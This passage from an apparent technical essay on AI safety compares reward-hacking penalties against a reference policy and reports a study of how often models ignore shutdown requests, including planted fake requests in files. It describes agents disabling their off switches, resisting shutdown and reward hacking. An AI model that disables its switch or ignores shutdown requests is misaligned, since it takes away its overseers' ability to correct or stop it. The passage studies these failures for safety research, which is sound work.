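| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
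| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

Every penalty prevented the worst failures, but penalties on actions barely improved on the reference in the pandemic simulation and did slightly worse than the reference for glucose. The difference between KL and chi-squared was often small. Each result also uses the best penalty weight for that case, chosen using the true reward, which a designer normally can't see.

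Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, avoid that by training the agent against the worst reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy, and choosing r by worst-case performance. Their agents did better in the worst case than agents trained with the earlier method. But the correlation doesn't constrain the true reward in situations the reference policy never visits, so the worst case there has no limit. Liu and colleagues left runs that reached such situations out of the worst-case scores and separately reported how much time agents spent in them. If nobody in the data ever disabled a switch, the scores omit runs in which the agent disables one.

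### Dropping or moving the reference

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that several recent projects dropped the KL penalty for tasks where a fixed rule checks the answer, because it slows training and may not improve results. Ackermann and colleagues instead steer training away from sharp peaks in the reward, where small changes in an answer produce large changes in its score, because they expect the reward to be less accurate there. Their method did better than a KL penalty in their experiments. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that a KL penalty helped with an ordinary learned reward but made results worse with a deliberately pessimistic one.

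These methods address mistakes in the reward. But in the switch example, the agent gains 4 by disabling its switch even if the task reward is accurate. Without a reference, the designer has to give the agent some other reason to leave the switch alone.

Another option is to periodically reset the reference to the current model, which Ackermann and colleagues found improved training on a summarization task. But resets weaken the protection against an agent disabling its switch. With a KL weight of 2, the first round of training raises the rate of disabling from 1 to 7 percent. After a reset, a second round raises it to 36 percent, the same as a single round with a weight of 1, and after another reset, a third raises it to 80 percent. Harms's one-minute counterfactual allowed the same kind of gradual drift.

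### Current models as references

A developer who trains an existing model further might use that model as the reference, so it matters how often current models accept shutdown. Biyani and colleagues measured this by inserting a shutdown request into a recorded task and asking the model to continue from there. They used 50 tasks from each of two software benchmarks and 50 recorded sessions with real developers. They tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests.

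When the models could check a request's signature, they failed to comply in 3.6 percent of tests on Terminal-Bench 2, 0.8 percent on the other benchmark and 1.4 percent in the developer sessions. The researchers also ran a smaller test without the check and planted 32 fake requests for each model in files and query results. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Failed to comply, with check | Failed to comply, without check | Stopped for a fake request |
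|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

For a top-10% quantilizer, the limit is ten times the reference's rate. With the signature check, the limit is 3 percent for GPT-5.6-Sol and 39 percent for Kimi K3, but there is no limit for Qwen. Without the check, there is also no limit for Fable 5, even though it had the lowest rate with the check. The three most capable models in the maths study from the first section resisted so often that the limit would be useless.

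In the developer sessions, four of the models complied in all 3,000 of their tests. If the tests were independent, a true failure rate of up to about 0.1 percent would still be plausible, and a top-10% quantilizer could raise that to 1 percent. The uncertainty is greater than this because the tests reused the same 50 sessions.

These figures also measure something milder than disabling a switch. In most of the benchmark failures, the model carried on with its task, and the tests didn't execute its commands. A model might sometimes ignore requests without ever sabotaging the mechanism behind them, and obeying every request wouldn't rule out disabling a switch that gets in its way, so a designer would have to measure both behaviors.

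### Corrigibility outside the data

A learned reference policy protects an agent's off switch only if the behaviour it learned includes accepting correction. Data about people may not contain that behaviour, because people can't be switched off. Records of good engineers show how they respond when a project is cancelled, but not how they would respond to a button that switches them off while they work. A policy trained on those records has to extrapolate to that case, and the agent is then measured against the extrapolated behaviour.

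A designer can add examples of agents that stop when asked, report broken switches and repair them. But the agent may later face a switch that works differently, a request from someone whose authority is unclear, or a much more valuable task. If the reference would disable the switch 1 percent of the time in the tests and 30 percent of the time in one of these situations, the quantilizer's probability of disabling it is limited to 10 percent in the tests but has no useful limit in the new situation. The designer therefore has to know how the reference would respond to correction in situations its data doesn't cover, or give the agent a reliable way to recognize them and ask for help.
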